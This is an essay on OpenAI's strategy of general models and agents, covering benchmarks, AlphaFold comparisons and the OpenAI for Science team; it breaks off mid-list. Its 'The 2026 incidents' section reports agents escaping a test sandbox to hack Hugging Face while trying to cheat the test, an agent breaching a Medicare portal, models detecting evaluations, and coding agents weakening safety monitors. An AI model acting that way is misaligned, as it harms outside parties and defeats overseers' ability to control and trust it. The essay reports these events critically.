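# OpenAI's bet on general assistants and agents, and OpenAI for Science

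## The prediction and the two strategies, to mid-2025

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is trying to build artificial general intelligence through general-purpose models. These models learn from broad data, and people use them for conversation, programming, office work and research. Other researchers, including some at rival laboratories, see more promise or less danger in narrow models, which are built and trained for one domain or task. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The choice between general and narrow models affects how AI might help science and how much freedom to act AI systems would have.

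In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put a date on the general strategy. He wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", and that they may "materially change the output of companies". An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software.

The second claim is much harder to satisfy than the first. A firm could give an agent work an employee used to do and still produce the same amount in a year, because staff spent the saved hours checking the agent's work or because the task was too small to matter. Whether agents joined the workforce therefore depends partly on which claim one tests. Altman hedged both with "may" and gave no measure for either.

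Five months later, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman gave a schedule in which his confidence drops with each year. He wrote that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", with programming as his example. Systems that can work out novel insights "will likely" arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. So by June he was treating the first half of the January prediction as fulfilled. On the second half, he wrote that AI amplifies the output of the people who use it and that some scientists report being two or three times more productive, but he gave no evidence about companies.

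Altman presented agents as a stage on the way to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A program that beats every human at chess but does nothing else would not qualify. Time reported in January 2025 that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, also had a private financial definition, under which AGI arrives once a system can generate the maximum profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors, which was then $100 billion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). In *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", which presumably means the Charter's definition. Time cited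 the commentator Gary Marcus, who rejected the idea that AGI was basically a solved problem.

### Why OpenAI expected one model to beat many

OpenAI gave part of the reasoning before ChatGPT, in a July 2019 post. It noted that AI systems still required a lot of manual engineering for each well-defined task. It argued that an AGI would master more fields than any one human and see connections between disciplines that no human could. It named climate change, health care and education as problems that cross disciplines. If skill in one field carries over to another, a model that has learned many fields should do better on such problems than a collection of models that have each learned one.

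Reasoning models gave the argument a more practical form. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. This training relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checker rewards good answers, and the rewarded ways of working become more likely. OpenAI found that the results of o1, its first such model, improved both with more of this training and with more computation while answering. Neither method is specific to one subject, so a better training method can in principle improve the same model's programming, mathematics and chemistry together, whereas improving AlphaFold does not improve weather forecasting.

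Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the company licensed technology to fund its work on AGI. Altman admitted in *Reflections* that the founders had "no idea we would have to build a product company", or that they would need so much capital. By June 2025 he was describing a flywheel in which the economic value of AI pays for the infrastructure that runs more powerful systems. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he credited users and customers with making the work possible.

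The financial argument was the weakest of the three in early 2025. Time reported that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, expected no profit before 2029, and lost money even on its $200-a-month subscription. Customers were paying for some of the research, and investors were paying for the rest because they expected the general strategy to work.

### A test from competitive programming

OpenAI had some evidence of its own on whether general training can replace specialist engineering. Its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two systems on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for school students. The maximum score was 600 points, and a gold medal required about 360.

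The first system, o1-ioi, competed live under the contestants' rules. OpenAI's researchers started from the general model o1, gave it further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, and then designed a procedure around it:

1. They split each problem into its scored subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. The model wrote code to generate 256 random test inputs, and the system grouped together all the programs that gave identical outputs on them.
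3. A formula ranked the groups, using a learned quality score and penalties for failed tests. The researchers had tuned its weights on earlier olympiads.
4. The system submitted the best candidates, at most 50 per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The researchers dropped nearly all of this for the second system, an early version of the general model o3. The model received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 candidate solutions, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. They also rated the systems on simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming competition website.

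| System | Strategy built by hand for contests | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | No | 1673 | Not given |
| o1-ioi | Yes | 2214 | 213 with 50 submissions per problem |
| o1-ioi, relaxed limit | No selection | Not given | 362.14 with 10,000 submissions per problem |
| o3, early versions | No | 2724 | 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem |

The hand-built procedure added nearly 60 points, since fifty random picks from the same candidates would have scored 156 on average. But 213 points put o1-ioi only at the 49th percentile of contestants. The score under the relaxed limit shows that the model had already written programs good enough for gold, but the procedure could not find them among the failures. o3 reached gold within the human limit. It had also learned a checking method that nobody had designed for it. When answers were hard to verify, it often wrote a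 slow, simple program that was sure to be right and compared its outputs with those of its fast one.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that such learned techniques were a "more than adequate replacement" for the hand-built ones. That is a fair conclusion from comparing the two models, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment. o3 had more reinforcement learning, and the version tested on the olympiad problems had also trained on more recent data. OpenAI ran it after the contest, although the problems postdated its training data and a search found no leak. The researchers also did not report a run of o3 with the o1-ioi procedure added, which would have measured how much specialist engineering could still improve the stronger model's results.

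The o1-ioi case also doesn't match the larger dispute, since o1-ioi was a general model with extra training in one field (a domain-tuned model) and some machinery around it, not a narrow model in AlphaFold's sense. Programming contests also suit reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can grade every answer.

Later work shows that hand-built strategies remained useful to people with weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used grouping, ranking and rotating submissions, much as o1-ioi had, to bring a freely downloadable OpenAI model to gold level on the 2025 olympiad. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), specialised training raised one model from 130 points to 291, and five rounds of refinement at answering time raised it to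 468, past the gold threshold of 438.3. On this evidence, specialist engineering greatly improves a given model, but a later general model may make the same gain without it.

Another result in OpenAI's paper more directly supports the claim that one training gain serves many uses. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks, o3 improved on o1 by 22.8% without any specialised strategy at answering time. The skill transferred from contest puzzles to software repair, but both are programming, and these results don't show whether it also carries over to biology.

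### AlphaFold and the case for narrow models

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. An average protein has roughly 10^300 possible shapes, far too many for any computer to try one by one. DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold on about 150,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades, from which it learned which folds are plausible. It can predict a new structure in seconds. Within a year DeepMind had run it on all 200 million known proteins and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put the results in a free database. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

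AlphaFold achieved this without browsing, sending messages or pursuing plans, which is much of its appeal to people who worry about agents. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AGI is best understood as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would prevent systems from combining all three at full strength. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he instead proposes "Tool AI", which includes capable narrow systems like AlphaFold and some general systems that are passive or below superhuman level. If a tool does act on its own, he wants a guarantee that limits its actions, with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure.

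Aguirre thinks science would lose little. "We don't need a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", he writes, because millions of human researchers could do far more with better tools. He accepts that cures would come later, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that a delayed benefit can still arrive, while a disaster from rushing may be permanent. This argument is strong if the risk of disaster is substantial, but it will be less persuasive to people who think the risk is small, because those who die waiting for a cure never receive the delayed benefit.

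The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio shares the worry but would remove an AI's goals rather than its breadth. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency needs intelligence, the means to act, and goals, and that taking away any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. They allow that a narrow agent, such as one operating a drug-discovery robot, might be safe enough because its intelligence is limited, though several narrow systems could still collude. Their main proposal, a "Scientist AI", would have a world model, which proposes causal theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. Researchers could use the probabilities to choose experiments, and the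 system itself would have no stake in the outcome.

This was still a research plan in 2025. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the methods behind the world model had worked only on theories from particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI models. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought the line between agents and non-agents was too sharp, and asked whether a less agentic system would be as able to "cure cancer" with the same amount of computation. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio granted that people want agents and are building them, and suggested first using non-agentic predictors to monitor them.

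Hassabis, unlike the others, wants AGI, and his company is building it. He disagrees with OpenAI about order and pace. Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* that Hassabis wished AI had stayed in the laboratory longer while researchers applied it to problems such as cancer. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said that a careful, CERN-like project would have reached AGI perhaps ten years later, and that researchers would meanwhile have used parts of the work to build specialised systems, "like more AlphaFolds". He pointed out that AlphaFold itself uses many ideas from general-purpose systems. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, he also listed advantages of the public race that ChatGPT set off: faster progress, wide public access, and testing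 that only millions of users can provide.

Advocates can also point out that a laboratory can measure whether a predicted protein structure is right. For drug design, Hassabis describes a computer search that ends with a wet-lab test (a test on real molecules or cells). There is no such measurement for a long series of decisions by an agent. However, this advantage comes more from the task than from the model. A laboratory can run the same test on a protein proposed by a general model, just as the same olympiad graders scored both o3 and o1-ioi.

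### Data and breadth

The usual objection to the narrow strategy is that few problems resemble protein folding. Hassabis gives three conditions for a problem that suits current techniques: a vast space of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn the structure of that space, and a clear objective to optimise. Protein folding met all three, though he says the 150,000 available structures were "just about enough". Biologists had spent decades determining those structures with very expensive equipment. A field with scattered, inconsistent or scarce measurements cannot easily build its own equivalent of AlphaFold.

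A simulator can sometimes make up for missing data. AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, learned chess and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. But researchers have no complete set of rules for a living cell, and Hassabis expects them to need several intermediate steps before they can simulate even a simple cell.

The other reply is that science needs breadth. A protein's structure is only a small part of what a drug developer needs to know. The developer must also decide which part of the protein to target, design a compound that binds there, and check that it doesn't affect the body's other proteins. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind, is building more models for these steps. Hassabis also expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining fields, which is close to what OpenAI argued in 2019.

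Aguirre answers that people can supply the breadth, because physicists already know physics and engineers can link narrow tools into larger systems that humans oversee. That works as long as research isn't limited by human attention. OpenAI was betting that it often is, and that a general model that had read across the literature could take on much of the connecting work. It announced OpenAI for Science on that premise in September 2025.

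## Agents at work, 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI announced its science team in September 2025, it had already been selling agents for eight months. All of them work in the same basic loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room. The software around the model takes a screenshot of a web browser and passes it to the model. The model makes a plan and chooses one action, such as typing the dates into a search box. The software carries out that action and takes another screenshot, which the model checks for the expected result. If the dates are there, the model continues with the plan. If a pop-up has covered the page, it deals with the pop-up first. The loop repeats until the model marks the booking as complete or hands control to the user, for example to approve a payment. Similarly, a programming agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and uses any error messages to choose its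 next edit.

Each step an agent takes builds on the ones before, so longer jobs are more likely to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the job, it completes a job of n steps with probability p^n. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A gain in reliability that users would hardly notice in a single answer can make an agent usable for long jobs.

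This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. In practice, an agent that misunderstands the request will probably go wrong at many steps. An agent can also notice that a page hasn't loaded and try again, and one that repairs nine errors out of ten does about as well as one that makes a tenth as many. Developers have therefore put a lot of work into checking. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so the testers added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the finished files, compares them with the client's brief and sends them back for revision until it approves them or the budget runs out.

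Long jobs also produce more text than a model can take in at once. Earlier versions of OpenAI's programming agent summarised the work so far and continued from the summary, which could leave out why a previous fix had failed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, introduced a version of the agent that keeps notes and can search its earlier work.

### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

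OpenAI released Operator, its first agent for general web tasks, in January 2025. It used a browser by viewing screenshots, clicking and typing, and could fill in forms or order groceries. At launch, OpenAI reported that the model behind it completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use on which people complete about 72%.

Deep research followed in February. It spends up to half an hour searching and reading the web, then writes a report with citations. OpenAI reported that it scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many academic fields. An error-prone agent is better suited to this kind of research than to booking, because a missed source weakens a report but a wrong click can end a transaction.

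Codex, OpenAI's most successful agent of 2025, was released in May. It works on a copy of a software project, where it fixes bugs or adds features, runs the tests and proposes the changes for a person to review. By September 2025 it could run on GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for programming, which solved 74.5% of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later merged Prism, its writing tool for scientists, into Codex.

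In July 2025 OpenAI combined the abilities of Operator and deep research in ChatGPT agent, which could browse, run code and produce spreadsheets or slides within one job. Hills, in *Researchers Find AI Agents Fail at Most Real-World Remote Work Tasks*, reported that the agent completed only 1.3% of 240 freelance projects, or about three, to a professional standard.

By late 2026 the main products were ChatGPT Work, for office tasks, and Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both run on the same two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Programming no longer needed a separate model, as the general strategy would predict. Their predecessor GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on an offline portion of OSWorld 2.0 and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. These scores include partial credit and come from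 a new version of the test, so they aren't directly comparable to Operator's 38.1%.

### The verdict at the end of 2025

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, argued against Altman's prediction a year after Altman made it. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, he accepted that Codex and its rival Claude Code had become impressive at programming, but he thought that skill had not spread to other jobs as the industry had expected. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had promised a ChatGPT that would do paperwork and book hotels. Newport's counterexample was a ChatGPT agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

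Newport cited two other critics who disagree about what comes next. Gary Marcus argued that language models would never deliver such agents, whatever developers built around them. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, complained of "overpredictions" but thought "Decade of the Agent" would describe the period better. Steady progress after 2025 would support Karpathy's objection, which concerns the schedule, and count against Marcus's.

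Even in programming, the big change came late in 2025, too late to have had much effect on a company's results for that year. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these tools closely, wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 felt like an "inflection point" that had opened up much harder coding problems.

Two new tests of other kinds of work gave very different results. OpenAI published one of them, GDPval, in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and supplied their own finished versions. A model received the request and any reference files, and made one attempt. Other professionals then compared its work with the human version without knowing which was which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in just under half of the comparisons and GPT-5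 in about 40%. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in 70.9%.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name to measure whether agents could complete real commissioned projects from beginning to end. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The human work took more than 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the agent's files with those of the paid professional, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. At launch, the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%.

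GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the test of freelance projects. Both measure whether the work is as good as a professional's, so most of the gap must come from differences in the tasks. A GDPval task is a clear request for a document or file. Many freelance projects require an agent to operate professional design or video software for a long time, and agents were worst at looking at a screen and clicking.

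Brand and Burnham (2026) pointed out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could automate a profession. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticized GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because they think the strongest models will matter most in a few fields such as chip design and biology.

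Newport was right that by the end of 2025 agents had joined the workforce in programming and hardly anywhere else. He also claimed in the post that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees, but that seemed less plausible by November 2026 than it had in January.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly:

| Results published | Best system | Best OpenAI system |
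|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, 2.5% | GPT-5, 1.7% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% | GPT-5.5, 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 20.8% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figures, which come from Anthropic's comparisons at the launch of Fable 5.2. OpenAI's model had gone from about one project in sixty to one in five, but Anthropic's had done twice as well. A general strategy can be right even if another company gains more from it than OpenAI does.

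Better models account for only part of the rise. For the mid-2026 round, the Center for AI Safety also gave agents better tools, the critic described above, and up to 24 hours per project. It set a spending limit of $150 per attempt for Fable 5. If every attempt had reached that limit, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average project was worth.

Someone would also have had to pick out the successful projects. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. An AI judge that the Center tried passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did.

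OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in an October 2026 article on the model's other test results. The newest GDPval scores are therefore less informative about OpenAI's progress.

Epoch AI, a research group, tried agents on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In February, one of its researchers tested AI on his own tasks, and it failed them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met about two-thirds of the grading criteria on a larger set of tasks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may save its author a day, but an employer couldn't publish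 it.

Newport's verdict therefore needs some revision. By late 2026, agents outside programming had become useful for parts of many jobs and could sometimes do a whole project, but they still failed often enough that a person had to check all their work.

### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's most detailed published evidence is about its own researchers. In its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it had met its goal from the previous autumn of building an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

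By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of task mattered as much as the length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported 79% success at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

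If errors were independent and nobody corrected them, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so the 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones. The actual rate was 35%. Agents may be correcting some of their mistakes, or researchers may be choosing long tasks that they expect agents to handle. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate doesn't fall as jobs take humans longer. Agents still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they can finish some long ones in minutes. The p^n formula explains why reliability matters within a job, but it is a poor way to predict which jobs an agent can do.

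OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise since March could also partly reflect better choices by people. The published success rates only cover tasks of up to eight hours, while the definition of the research intern includes tasks of a few days. The claim can still be true, since the definition allows for human direction, but the success rates don't show how well agents handle the longest tasks.

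The researchers value the agents highly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) described a survey of 101 people. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. Interviewees also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

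Outside evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research is mixed. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and it concerned a different company. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answered "No" based on early evidence from a new test. Automating research is harder than speeding it up, since agents can speed it up considerably while people still do the parts that limit its pace.

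Nearly two years after Altman's prediction, its more ambitious second half, that agents would change the output of companies, still lacked good support. OpenAI has shown that business customers use agents and models more. It found that weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November, with technical departments in the lead (Newsroom America, 2026). OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. But neither finding measures what firms produce. Hong and colleagues, who have no product to sell, observed that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its test scores.

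### The 2026 incidents

The freedom that makes agents useful also lets them do damage. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that they were trying to cheat on the test. METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored it. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents had crossed a boundary but were still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. This is a good reply to the claim that the agents were setting their own goals, but it doesn't lessen the harm to Hugging Face.

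A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the government did not learn of it until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California sued OpenAI in November, asking a court to order stronger safeguards because, its attorney general said, agents had escaped from testing environments at least 80 times. Advocates of narrow models had warned about this kind of risk.

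OpenAI responded to the July break-in by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. But slowing work on one model doesn't necessarily slow a company. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August because of its hacking ability, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models within a week.

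The company also built a test modelled on the break-in. It gives an agent a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether the agent goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. The system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, recorded more signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated.

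OpenAI therefore also monitors agents in ordinary use, checking their reasoning and actions and stopping actions that look unauthorised. This depends on the reasoning being readable and on the agents not tampering with the monitors. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's when testers asked the model to evade the monitors. On 20 October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

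## The OpenAI for Science team, September 2025 to April 2026

On 2 September 2025 Kevin Weil, who had been running OpenAI's products, announced that he was starting OpenAI for Science. Weil (2025) wrote that the goal was to build "the next great scientific instrument", a platform that would use AI to speed up discovery. He wanted to hire a few academics who were world-class in their fields, "completely AI-pilled" (thoroughly convinced of AI's importance) and good at explaining science. They would work with a small group of OpenAI researchers to "prove that AI models are ready to accelerate fundamental science". The team's job was therefore partly to persuade other scientists, which matters when reading the results it chose to publish.

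Weil gave four examples of what AI could already do. GPT-5 Pro had improved a bound in optimisation theory. GPT-5 had outlined proofs and suggested extensions for a paper on quantum field theory. A custom model had redesigned proteins that help make stem cells. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, had given GPT-5 measurements of nearly 1,300 metabolites from 150 people with chronic fatigue syndrome and 100 healthy people. He judged that it did better in under five minutes than his group had in more than a month. His best evidence was that GPT-5 reproduced almost all of the group's earlier findings. The new treatment targets it proposed were still untested.

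### Why the timing seemed right

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, collected the researchers' accounts. The model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours each without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42.

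Three former medallists graded each proof for OpenAI and had to agree on the score. *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* (Jackson, 2025) reported that a Google DeepMind researcher and a former OpenAI technology chief questioned whether the medal claim was valid. But DeepMind also reached gold level on the same problems, so there is little reason to doubt that language models could do mathematics of this difficulty by then.

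OpenAI's method mattered more for science than the medal did. An olympiad proof runs to several pages and can take an expert hours to grade, whereas a computer can grade a programming contest. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the team had developed general techniques for such hard-to-verify tasks rather than a model specifically for the olympiad. A year earlier, according to The Decoder (2025), DeepMind's silver-medal systems had combined a language model with elements of classic search algorithms. If general training could teach a model to write proofs, it might also help with research, where answers are often hard to check. Altman had forecast in June that systems able to find novel insights would arrive in 2026, and this result made the forecast easier to believe.

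Still, every olympiad problem has a solution that a talented teenager can find in an afternoon, while a researcher often doesn't know whether a solution exists. GPT-5 was also a different model from the one that won gold, and OpenAI did not plan to release the gold-winning model for several months.

### A specialised model among the examples

The protein example came from GPT-4b micro, which OpenAI developed for a project with Retro Biosciences, a company that studies ageing. OpenAI started with a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences, along with biological text and data on three-dimensional structures. Researchers used it to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, a set of proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that the redesigned proteins raised the expression of stem-cell markers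 more than 50-fold compared with the natural proteins. These markers are signs that a cell is becoming a stem cell. The result was a large improvement in an early laboratory step, but still far from a treatment.

This was the only one of Weil's four examples that involved making something new and testing it in a laboratory, and it came from a specialised model. In a comment that Weil included in the announcement, Brown wrote that the result was several months old and came from a "non-reasoning mini model", while OpenAI's latest models were "much more capable and general". He expected many more such results within about a year, but he did not cite a test showing that a general model had matched GPT-4b micro at designing proteins.

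### The step-size bound

The optimisation example is small enough to check. Gradient descent is a standard method for finding the lowest point of a function f. It starts somewhere and repeatedly moves downhill:

x_(n+1) = x_n − η∇f(x_n)

Here ∇f is the gradient, or slope, and η is the step size. In *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025) asked when each step is guaranteed to lower f by no more than the step before. If that holds, the plot of f against the number of steps is a convex curve, so a user who sees it flatten out knows that no sudden large drop will follow.

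The answer depends on a constant L, which limits how quickly the slope can change. The gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. For f(x) = x²/2, the slope at x is x, so L is 1. A function with sharper bends has a larger L and needs smaller steps. Mathematicians already knew that, for convex functions of this kind, gradient descent moves steadily towards the minimum whenever η is below 2/L.

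The first version of the paper proved that the curve is convex for step sizes up to 1/L and that it can fail to be convex above 1.75/L. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave this version to GPT-5 Pro and asked for a better condition. After about 17 minutes, the model produced a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L, which Bubeck checked. But Barzilai and his co-authors had already published a second version that proved convexity up to 1.75/L.

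No better bound is possible. In the counterexample, L is 1, and f equals x²/2 up to x = 1 and continues as a straight line from there. With η = 1.9 and a starting point of x = −1.8, the first step lowers f by 0.50 and the second by 1.08.

Both proofs find a lower bound on the difference between one drop and the next. GPT-5 Pro's bound is (3/(2L) − η) times a squared quantity, so it cannot be negative if η is at most 1.5/L. The human proof also compares the first point with the third, and weights three inequalities so that the leftover terms form another square. Its main coefficient is 7/(8L) − η/2, which is non-negative if η is at most 1.75/L.

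GPT-5 Pro had therefore closed two-thirds of the gap by a different method, but mathematicians already had a stronger result. In his original post, Bubeck had offered GPT-5 Pro's result as proof that the model could "prove new interesting mathematics". Weil repeated the example and called the paper one of Bubeck's, although Bubeck is not an author. In a later, more careful account, Bubeck listed the result as a rediscovery and estimated that some experts would have found it in hours and most in a few days. He added that OpenAI's internal models, given a few hours, had derived 1.75/L from the question alone.

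### Old solutions to Erdős problems

OpenAI's staff made a more damaging mistake of the same kind in October. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them as open or solved. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open", and that Weil then announced it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to Fortune (2025), Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had not known about. Weil deleted his post.

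GPT-5's work was still useful. One of the ten problems concerned the shadow that a certain set casts on a line. Christian Pommerenke had settled it in 1961, but only in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 found both papers and translated the German proof. Another solution used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem, so an ordinary search would probably have missed it.

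Within months, newer models were solving problems that really were open. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) listed four Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 had helped to settle by January, using software that checks proofs step by step. The mathematician Terence Tao validated the solutions, but warned that many Erdős problems had never had much attention and estimated that AI could solve only one or two per cent of the open ones with minimal human help. By late 2026 AI had solved far harder problems, but Tao's first point still applies to these early results, since a problem can stay open for fifty years when few people try it.

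### The GPT-5 case studies

The team's fullest account of its work came in November 2025. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, collected case studies from mathematics, physics, biology and other fields. Half of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the cases describe a researcher using GPT-5 on a problem from their own field. Some are rediscoveries and literature searches. Four are new results in mathematics:

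- a solution to Erdős problem 848, on sets of whole numbers
- a higher lower bound on the cost of "convex body chasing", in which an algorithm must keep moving into new regions without knowing which will come next
- an inequality about how often certain small shapes occur in trees, which are networks without loops
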